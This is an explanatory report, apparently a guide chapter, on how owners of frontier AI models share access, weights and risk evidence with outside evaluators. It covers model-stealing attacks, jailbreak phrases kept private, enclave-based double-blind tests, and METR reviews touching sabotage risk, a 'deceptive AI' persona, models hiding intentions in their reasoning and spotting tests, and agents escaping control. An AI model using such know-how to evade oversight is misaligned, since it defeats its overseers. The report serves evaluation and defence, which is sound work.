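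Larch's owner should allow for official requests for information in its contracts, even if no regulator has contacted it. A confidentiality clause that forbids the evaluator to speak to anyone could force it to either break the contract or refuse an authority that asks for its findings. The clause should therefore let the evaluator answer lawful requests and alert the authorities to serious danger, and should state whether the evaluator has to tell the owner when it does either.

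## Giving access to the model itself

Once both sides have signed, the owner has to give the researcher access to the model. It can choose among six channels, from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights. Deeper access usually lets the researcher do more, but it also exposes more of the model and can be harder to revoke.

### Six channels

| Channel | What a researcher can do | What can leak | How the owner can withdraw it |
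|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Ask questions and read the answers | Answers for training an imitation; ways past the safeguards | Close the account |
| Research API | Also read token probabilities and the model's written reasoning | More information per answer, which makes imitation easier | Switch off the extra signals |
| Version without refusals | See what the model can do when it doesn't decline | Dangerous answers | Shut that version down |
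| Fine-tuning through the API | Train the model on the researcher's own examples | The abilities of an altered model without safeguards | Delete the altered model |
| Inspection on the owner's machines | Read or change the weights and activations | The model's structure; the weights too, if files can leave | End the session and cancel the login |
| Copy of the weights | Anything the researcher has the computing power for | The whole model | Ask the researcher to delete it |

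Withdrawing access stops future use but doesn't retrieve what the researcher has already seen. In every channel except the last, the owner still runs the model and can switch it off. Bluemke and colleagues count this as a strength of API access, because an owner that discovers a harmful ability can react. However, switching the model off during a study can ruin the study.

The extra signals in a research API help researchers, but they also help competitors copy the model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The full reasoning can show a researcher that the model recognised it was being tested. A competitor could use the same text as worked examples to train its own model.

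A request for a "version without refusals" can mean a base model, which has had only pre-training, or a helpful-only model, which has had all the usual post-training except training to refuse. A commenter on the mid-2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* recalls that outsiders could easily get the base model of GPT-4, but few wanted it because it was much less useful than the finished product. The same commenter says companies are more reluctant to share helpful-only models. Larch's biological-misuse evaluator should ask for the helpful-only version, because a base model follows instructions poorly and might look less capable than it is.

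Fine-tuning through the API keeps the weights on the owner's servers, but it may produce a dangerous model with no safeguards. The owner should restrict access to that model to the evaluator's account and delete the model when the test ends.

When researchers inspect a model on the owner's machines, a cap on outgoing data protects the weights and barely hinders the research. Larch's weights take up 140 GB, so at 100 megabytes (MB) a day a thief would need 1,400 days to remove them, or almost a year if the file were compressed to a quarter of its size. The raw activations would be too large to export even without a cap. If Larch has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 two-byte numbers, every token generates about 1.3 MB, and the 23 million tokens of the hiring study would generate 30 terabytes. Researchers therefore have to run the analysis on the owner's machines and need to export only the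 results.

Giving out a copy of the weights is the only form of access that the owner can't later revoke. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The report also describes WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing messages. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned it from GPT-J, whose weights anyone could download.

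### Copying a model through its answers

An owner that keeps its training code private may still reveal some of the same information to anyone with an API account. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes one of the attacks that Hurel and colleagues cite. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and learned the models' width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the width and estimated that recovering the final layer would cost less than $2,000.

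An owner would normally class a model's width as replication material, so in this case access to the model took the place of disclosing a small part of that material. The other layers stayed secret, and nobody could have run a model with what the researchers obtained.

Copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, known as distillation, takes far more queries but produces something usable. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by querying OpenAI's models automatically on a large scale. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in. The accusation came from a competitor and doesn't establish how much DeepSeek's models owe to OpenAI's. A company that distils a model still needs its own training software, chips and usually a model to start from. The answers mainly replace the examples it would otherwise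 have to collect for post-training.

An owner watching research accounts for signs that someone is copying the model can learn more from the type of answers requested than from the number of queries. The hiring study needs 38,400 answers from Larch, but each can be a single word. A researcher who asked for the same number of worked solutions, at 2,000 tokens each, would collect about 77 million tokens of useful training text. A cap on queries would treat both researchers alike. The owner can instead compare the amount and kind of text each researcher collects with their test plan.

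### One evaluation in five parts

Information can also leak from the researcher to the owner. An evaluator who sends test questions through an API shows them to the owner in plain text, and they may end up in later training data even if nobody intends it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. The owner could instead send its weights to the evaluator, but as far as Trask and colleagues know, no owner of a leading closed model has done so just to keep a test secret.

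In one test, neither side had to hand over its secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

Structured transparency, the framework behind this work, divides the problem into five parts. The definitions and most of the tools below come from Bluemke and colleagues.

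| Part | Meaning | In this evaluation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Processing information without being able to read it | Google can't read the questions, and AVERI can't read the weights | Secure enclaves; homomorphic encryption; secure multi-party computation |
| Output privacy | Stopping results from revealing the inputs | AVERI can't work out the weights from the answers | Limits on what leaves; differential privacy |
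| Input verification | Checking where an input came from | The weights belong to the model that Google named | Digital signatures; zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | Checking how a result came about | The agreed programs produced the answers | Signed reports from the chip; zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | Controlling who can change the arrangement | Neither side can run or alter the test alone | Joint approval in software; contracts |

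The main tool in the pilot was a secure enclave, a sealed environment on a computer chip that even the computer's operator can't look into. A double-blind test runs as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of the software it is running and compares this with what it expected.
3. If necessary, each party supplies a mock version of its model or questions so that the other can write code that fits.
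4. Each uploads its code and secret material over an encrypted connection.
5. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to the agreed recipients.
7. The enclave shuts down.

To provide input privacy, the chip creates a new encryption key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who examined the memory or disk would find only encrypted data.

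Output verification depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of every layer of software as it loads, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. A matching fingerprint shows that the chip loaded the expected software, but people also need to know what that software does. Ideally, anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

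This is harder when the code itself is secret. Google doesn't want to show outsiders how it runs its models, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI could then approve the code without being able to read all of it.

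A report on the software doesn't show whether the weights are the ones customers use. For input verification, the evaluator would also need a fingerprint of the weights file and another from the service that customers reach. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted public registry of models and audits, which could store these fingerprints.

An enclave alone doesn't provide output privacy, because a model's answers reveal something about it wherever it runs. The owner can choose to release only total scores, but then the evaluator can't check individual answers. In the pilot, AVERI staff decrypted the outputs and judged the answers themselves. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a single item from a set of results. It is useful for publishing statistics, but the noise it adds could make a written answer unreliable as evidence.

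Flow governance is mostly about who controls which actions. In the pilot's design, the code runs only after both parties have approved it, and the party that rents the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving further approval rights to outside groups, such as funders or organisations that protect vulnerable people. Larch's owner could require a biosecurity body's approval before anyone fine-tunes the helpful-only version.

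### What the tools cost and what people have run

Enclaves are currently the practical choice for large models. Trask and colleagues say they add less than 5% to the computing needed, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with data without decrypting them, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation divides the work so that no participant sees the others' data. According to Bluemke and colleagues, it needs less computation but many more messages between participants.

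A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model produced an answer without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip. On one small network, producing the proof took about 75 times as long as running the network, according to a calculation in *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a post on the company noze's blog. At that rate, proving a one-hour test would take more than three days. A result from one small network is weak evidence of how long a proof would take for a model like Larch.

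Staff work has taken more time than computing. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used OpenMined's program PySyft to submit, approve and run code. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the calculation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The transfer and the calculation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this.

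That trial protected no real secrets, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's data. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed the central goal of protecting two organisations' confidential material.

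The Gemini pilot was the first double-blind AI evaluation, according to its participants. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google can't see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators can't see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

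The evidence for the evaluators' side is weaker than this suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Its services also signed and checked the reports on the software, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the operating system. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, so the approved-list check didn't cover it. AVERI knowingly accepted this set-up, which protected it much better than an ordinary API would have but still required it to trust Google. An evaluator that wants more protection could ask to use a competing cloud company's machines and a separate service to check the reports.

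Larch is also too large for the pilot's setup, which used a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Its weights alone take up 140 GB. Splitting a model across several chips creates new risks, because the timing of messages between the chips can reveal information about the model. According to noze, NVIDIA also doesn't claim that its H100 chip resists sophisticated physical attacks.

PySyft has also been useful for studying more than finished models. EleutherAI and OpenMined used it to let outsiders investigate a language model's non-public training data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions work with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, whose earlier plans covered the recommendation systems of Twitter and Microsoft. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations and intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards.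 In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic announced its research on related methods for protecting its weights and its users' data.

An enclave would be excessive for the hiring study of Larch, because the questions are ordinary job applications and the group can write new ones if they leak. An enclave makes more sense for a secret set of questions about biological weapons, because such questions are costly to write and dangerous to share.

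### Matching safeguards to threats

Hurel and colleagues offer a way to decide which safeguards each channel needs. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and built a matrix of threats and types of access. The table gives their ratings for the types of access closest to the channels above. A dash means they considered the threat not applicable.

| Threat | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Reaching the servers |
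|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a working copy | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Altering the model so that it misbehaves | – | – | High | Medium |
| Getting round the safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Using the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
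| Theft of a researcher's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts permission | Medium | – | High | High |

A rating of "high" means an attack would be much harder without this type of access. The ratings therefore don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and apply them only to closed models.

Asking the model questions is rated "high" for the risk of getting round the safeguards, but many evaluators are there to try exactly that, so restricting their questions would defeat the purpose. The danger is that a successful method spreads before the model's owner has fixed the fault, so the owner and the evaluator should agree on how and when the evaluator will report it.

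This column, for changing a model's internals, looks like the most dangerous type of access, though it covers both fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights. Altering a model is riskiest when other people then use the altered version. If Larch's evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that nobody else uses, the owner can concentrate on preventing misuse of that copy.

The matrix has no column for a version of the model without refusals or for a copy of the weights outside the owner's control. Its labels can also be misleading, because Hurel and colleagues borrow the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but move the model's full written reasoning from AL1 to AL2.

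The following safeguards for Larch combine Hurel and colleagues' suggestions with the limits discussed above.

| Channel | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Public or research API | Logins that expire on the last day; hardware security keys; checks for unusual patterns of queries |
| Version without refusals | Named, vetted users; a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities to the owner |
| Fine-tuning | A separate copy, closed to everyone else and deleted after the test |
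| Inspection | A cap on outgoing data; records of each session; security screening of researchers |
| Copy of the weights | An enclave instead of an ordinary copy; a duty to destroy the data |

Login security matters in every channel, because anyone who steals a researcher's login gets the same access as the researcher. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. An evaluator with standing access to several AI companies would be a similarly attractive target. Making logins expire automatically is a simple way to reduce this risk, and it also shuts off forgotten accounts.

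Other safeguards can get in the way of the research. To prevent distillation, Hurel and colleagues want contracts to prohibit certain kinds of data logging during an evaluation. But an evaluator has to keep transcripts, or nobody can check its findings. Larch's owner would do better to allow transcripts to be stored securely for a fixed period and forbid anyone to train a model on them.

### The gap between employees and outsiders

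An evaluator can have the right channel and still be working with an older model than the company's own staff. *Model access for third-parties* calls this difference the model access gap. Its author lists five causes, starting with the one expected to be most serious:

- the company never releases its best model;
- it releases the model months after employees begin using it;
- the public version has safeguards that employees don't face;
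- outsiders can't afford enough use, or the company limits it;
- outsiders can't fine-tune the model for their own work.

The post mainly concerns outsiders who use AI to do their work faster, for example to write research software. Its author expects public models to run three to six months behind internal ones and argues that this delay will matter more as progress speeds up. In a forecast from the AI Futures model, the best internal model in February 2029 makes software research 84 times as fast. A model three months older makes it 9 times as fast, and one six months older 3.3 times. Outsiders with a three-month delay would work at roughly a ninth of the insiders' speed. For June 2028, the same delay reduces the speed-up only from 2.8 times to about 2. These figures depend on a forecast of very rapid progress, and the author thinks they overstate the gap because much of the outsiders'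 work isn't software research.

The case for closing the gap holds even if that forecast is wrong. If employees use a model for three months before any outsider can examine it, outside findings come too late to affect that use. One commenter considers access for studying models about as important as access for using them. Studying them calls for different permissions, such as fine-tuning the model, viewing its internals, and writing the start of its answer.

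The author didn't expect safeguards to matter much and hadn't heard outside researchers complain about them, but several people replied that safeguards had caused them problems. One said that filters against cyberattacks had seriously hindered their group's research on controlling AI, including work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A strategy researcher, who mostly reviewed documents and thought through arguments, said Anthropic's Fable model had blocked their work fairly often within about five days. These are a few people's early impressions, but the filters clearly affected harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

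Access also varied between evaluators. According to the comments, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release, while Apollo had no access to Fable without its filter on AI research. That filter would interfere with measuring how well Fable does AI research.

Companies can reasonably object that outside access adds a risk of leaks, and that an organisation known to have special access attracts hackers. A fine-tuning service may also reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. One commenter answers that a company could admit outsiders without much extra risk if there were about one for every five employees with access. This is plausible only if the outsiders' security is about as good as the company's, or if their access exposes less than an employee's account does.

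The same commenter makes a stronger argument that admitting outsiders should come to require less extra security work. AI companies increasingly want systems that stay safe even if an attacker obtains an employee's access, and a fine-tuning service built to withstand a hostile employee could also serve an outside researcher. This answers the security objection fairly well for APIs and for work on the owner's machines, but not for a copy of the weights, which those systems would no longer protect.

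Some commenters also defended keeping special access secret, partly so that companies would not get requests from other groups. Others objected that an evaluator should be able to say publicly whether safeguards had restricted its tests. Readers need that information to interpret a result, and it gives an attacker little help once the test is over. Larch's owner could let evaluators publish which version they tested, which safeguards were active, and how many days after employees they first used the model.

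## Sharing evaluation results and other risk-analysis material

Risk-analysis material shows researchers what the model owner's tests found. Researchers with access to the model can then run new tests instead of repeating the owner's, and can check whether the owner's conclusions follow from the evidence. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with test results for each new model, and expects to publish a broader risk report every three to six months. The public version of a risk report usually leaves out some text, so outside reviewers ask for the full version and the evidence behind it.

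### What to put in the package

The package should let a reviewer follow the owner's reasoning from the raw results to the conclusion. For Larch, it would contain:

| Material | What to include | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tasks | Every question, with the scoring rules | Whether the test measures the danger in question |
| Settings | Model version, standing instructions, tools, token limits, attempts per question | Whether Larch had a fair chance to show its ability |
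| Raw transcripts | Full inputs, written reasoning, tool use and answers | Whether Larch failed, refused or cheated |
| Failed runs | Crashes, abandoned tests and unreported versions, with reasons | Whether the owner reported only convenient results |
| Data documentation | Subjects the owner filtered out; test questions it found in the data | Whether Larch had seen the answers |
| Safeguards | What each one blocks, how often it errs, and which traffic it covers | Whether the protection matches the risk |
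| Known incidents | Misbehaviour, leaks and safeguard failures, in testing and in use | Whether the safeguards work outside tests |

The reviewer also needs a count of all the material that exists. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, but they made their major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. If Larch's owner reports 500 test runs and hands over 460 transcripts, the reviewer knows to ask for the other 40.

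Owners tend to neglect incidents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. An owner's claim that it found no worrying incidents is weak evidence if nobody looked for them carefully.

Documents won't cover every assumption, so a reviewer should also ask direct questions. METR uses an assurance checklist of statements that the owner confirms or declines to confirm, with a short explanation for each. The checklist it gave Anthropic had ten main statements. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic's own staff had seen. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had earlier used this method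 with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the company's answers made METR more confident that the test scores weren't misleading. The answers are only the owner's word, but they commit the owner to specific statements that an employee or a later investigation could contradict.

### What a reviewer can't check from a headline score

Suppose Larch's owner gives it 200 questions about fixing failed biology lab procedures. Larch answers 40 correctly, and the owner reports the 20% score as a sign that Larch has little knowledge of the subject.

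The transcripts might show that Larch refused 100 of the questions and ran out of tokens on another 20. It attempted only the other 80 and got half of them right. Its true ability may be below 50%, because the questions it refused may be harder, but 20% is clearly too low an estimate for anyone worried about what Larch could do after an attacker removes its refusals. The headline score alone doesn't show whether Larch didn't know the answers, refused to give them, or was cut off by a badly chosen token limit.

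An evaluation score also depends on how much effort went into producing it. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that take more than tens of minutes. METR thought that a very expensive set-up, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let the model do hour-long software tasks reliably, and noted that Anthropic had published no results from such set-ups. METR considered this a minor issue because few people would pay for so many attempts and hour-long tasks are still far from what sabotage would require. A reviewer can make that judgement only if the owner discloses how many attempts it allowed.

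Unreported runs can distort a score in the other direction. If an evaluator fine-tunes ten equally good versions of Larch and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best version will on average score 4.6 points above the typical one. Reporting the best version's score is reasonable when the aim is to find the worst that Larch could do. But a reader who compares that score with one from another model's only run will be misled, so the evaluator should retest the best version on new questions.

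Outside checks are rare even for published research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8%, and one person did all the scoring.

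### Results that are dangerous to publish

The evidence that convinces a reviewer can also help someone cause harm. A transcript in which Larch correctly explains how to rescue a failed experiment proves that it can do this, but also contains the instructions. An attacker can use scores by topic to see where Larch would be most useful. Anyone can use a phrase that gets past Larch's refusals until the owner fixes the fault.

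The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes information hazards, where the published knowledge is itself harmful, from attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a way of misusing AI. Attention hazards are harder to remove by cutting details, because even a summary can alert people to the misuse.

Public text can also end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic described some weaknesses of its safeguards only in the unredacted version of its August 2026 report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's 2025 review ends with a canary, a unique string that lets developers find the document and filter it out of training data. A canary works only if developers look for it, so it can't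 replace redaction.

### The Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts material from biological-safety evaluations into three tiers. It developed the tiers in discussions with experts and describes them as its member companies' preliminary thinking.

| Tier | Who may see it | Usual contents | Contents that may move, depending on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; field; outline of methods; who took part; limitations; full methods and results for public tests | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
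| Trusted network | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers | In-depth methods | Detailed threat scenarios; detailed results; ways of improving the model's performance |
| Private | Those responsible for safeguards or for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator and security agencies | Training data; private test sets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

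In borderline cases, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create a hazard. Details of specific weaknesses can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a set period, such as 12 months.

How much an owner should publish depends on the results. Some experts told the Forum that an owner who claims a model lacks a dangerous ability should show more evidence, since outsiders need it to check the claim and the results reveal less that could cause harm. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the owner may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This precaution makes sense, but a reader of a short report can't tell whether the findings were dangerous or the testing was poor. An owner can help by publishing the method and the number of tests whatever the outcome.

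The experts also disagreed about techniques that improve a model's performance, such as fine-tuning. Many wanted these to be public, but the Forum didn't find enough agreement, so it put them in the trusted-network tier. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the general approach or the number of hours spent. The hours matter because a low score after 200 hours of work is much better evidence of safety than the same score after two hours.

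Commercial interests also influence the tiers. The Forum cites both proprietary concerns and misuse as reasons to keep training data private, so the owner's inventory should show which applies.

The four-level disclosure ladder in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* is less specific than the Forum's tiers about which material belongs at each level, but it requires researchers to register anything they hold back for later, which the Forum doesn't ask for. An owner can use the Forum's tiers to sort material and also keep a register of what is held back.

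### One result for Larch

The non-profit evaluator now repeats the biology test on the helpful-only version of Larch, which doesn't refuse. This version gets 88 of the 200 questions right (44%). After 90 hours of fine-tuning work, the best version gets 126 right (63%), with a 95% margin of error of about seven points. Twelve biologists with doctorates averaged 55%. The evaluator also finds a phrase that makes the ordinary version of Larch answer most of the questions it would otherwise refuse.

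| Item | Tier | What the owner and evaluator do |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and field | Public | State that the test concerned failed laboratory procedures in biology, without naming the branch |
| Method | Public, in outline | Describe the 200 written questions and give one harmless example |
| Participants | Public | Give the biologists' number and qualifications |
| Model | Public | Name the exact versions of Larch |
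| Main scores | Public | Report 20%, 44% and 63%, and the biologists' 55% |
| Limitations | Public | Explain that good written answers don't prove that a user could do the work in a laboratory |
| Fine-tuning method | Trusted network | Publish only the 90 hours |
| Scores by topic | Trusted network | Share them with a government biosecurity agency and vetted researchers |
| Phrase that gets past refusals | Private | Keep it between the owner and the evaluator until the owner has fixed the fault |
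| Questions, answers and fine-tuning examples | Private | Store them securely; delete the dangerous answers as agreed |

The main scores are the difficult case. The owner should publish the 63% even if it decides that beating the biologists crosses a threshold, in which case the Forum's guidance would let it publish only "high risk". While the weights are private, an outsider can't fine-tune Larch without the owner's help, so the score is of little practical use to an attacker. Readers can also understand any decision about the weights better from the score than from a label.

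For the phrase, the owner can state in the public report that it has withheld one way around the refusals and will describe it after a repair. This doesn't help anyone find the phrase, but it stops readers from taking the 20% score as proof that the refusals are reliable.

### What METR asked Anthropic for

METR received much of this material when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In the report METR reviewed in 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) made the full text available to METR, but removed passages from the public version if they would increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public.

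METR began on 20 August and published on 28 October. It received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence that Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. After reading this and the answers to its checklist, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked that its monitoring systems were accurate;
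- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early checkpoints, and what Anthropic did about it;
- how Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective computing power between models;
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning;
- whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents it relied on.

Anthropic first answered the question about written reasoning by saying that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised several sections of the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised during training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Harmless-looking reasoning is then weaker evidence that the model has no such intentions.

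METR had less success in checking what Anthropic told it. It couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one, a volunteer, by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't confirm much about a whole company.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons, the balance between secrecy and openness, and whether the missing text mattered to the conclusions. It found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked where Anthropic had cut text. Only two cuts affected METR's assessment, one about the growth in computing power and the other about the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public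 summary of what these passages covered, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence METR had seen.

### Agreeing with a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support

For each of Anthropic's claims, METR separately assessed the information and the reasoning, and said whether it agreed. In 2025 it agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. It thought Anthropic was overconfident about detecting hidden problems, because a model might learn during training to recognise tests and behave well in them without writing about it. METR therefore based its agreement partly on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models.

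An earlier draft of that review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The public got the better report but couldn't see most of what had been wrong with the original.

METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised document it received on 3 March. Each review has an appendix that explains the differences (METR, 2026). Anthropic had shared with METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from unreleased tests, so it didn't depend entirely on evidence that Anthropic had chosen.

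In May METR again published an original and an updated review, this time of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

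METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR doubted the survey evidence and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If a reviewer agrees with a report's conclusion but finds the evidence insufficient, the owner could quote only the agreement and claim that an independent reviewer had endorsed the report. A review's summary should therefore state both whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusion and whether the owner's evidence is sufficient.

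### Approval by four companies at once

METR's joint report of May 2026 examined the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review non-public evidence.

backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, describes two steps. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over the text. Approving the evidence separately lets a company protect a secret without rewriting a conclusion that depends on it.

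A company could still approve only the favourable facts. METR addressed this with a statement at the top of the public report that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know how much they are taking on trust. A reviewer of Larch could add a similar one-sentence statement, which the owner should agree to before the work starts.

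### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models up to 15 July. Anthropic gave METR a private version, along with extensive other data, and METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November.

The most important disagreement was over whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, a threshold set in the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other inputs.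 The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that the company had updated this threshold since its previous report, so readers can't compare the two reports' verdicts directly.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the public learned in August that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, though the company didn't believe AI had doubled its pace. Readers could see that this was a close judgment. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a blog post about the report, pointed out that Anthropic showed its models' abilities growing faster than linearly while maintaining that this didn't amount to a doubling.

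In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This doesn't establish that Anthropic was wrong, but it shows that an informed reviewer could doubt an answer that the public had little means of checking.

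When progress is close to the threshold, small choices in the analysis can determine whether it has been crossed. Suppose a company's models now gain 21 points a year on an index of ability. If they gained 10 points a year before AI helped, progress has more than doubled. But if the company picks a slightly faster period as its baseline, when models gained 11 points a year, the ratio is 1.9, below the threshold of 2. To check the choice of baseline, a reader would need the score and date of every model, including those the company never released.

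By August, Anthropic had disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model and which it didn't plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders knew about the model but couldn't test it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that ability had jumped once and otherwise improved steadily. He thinks the internal models' scores rule out that interpretation.

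The cause of the speed-up was just as hard to judge from outside. METR could use scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's estimates of their progress, and interviews with its researchers, according to a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Much of this is still private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published the same day as the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

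In November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The study describes the situation in October, so her conclusion doesn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

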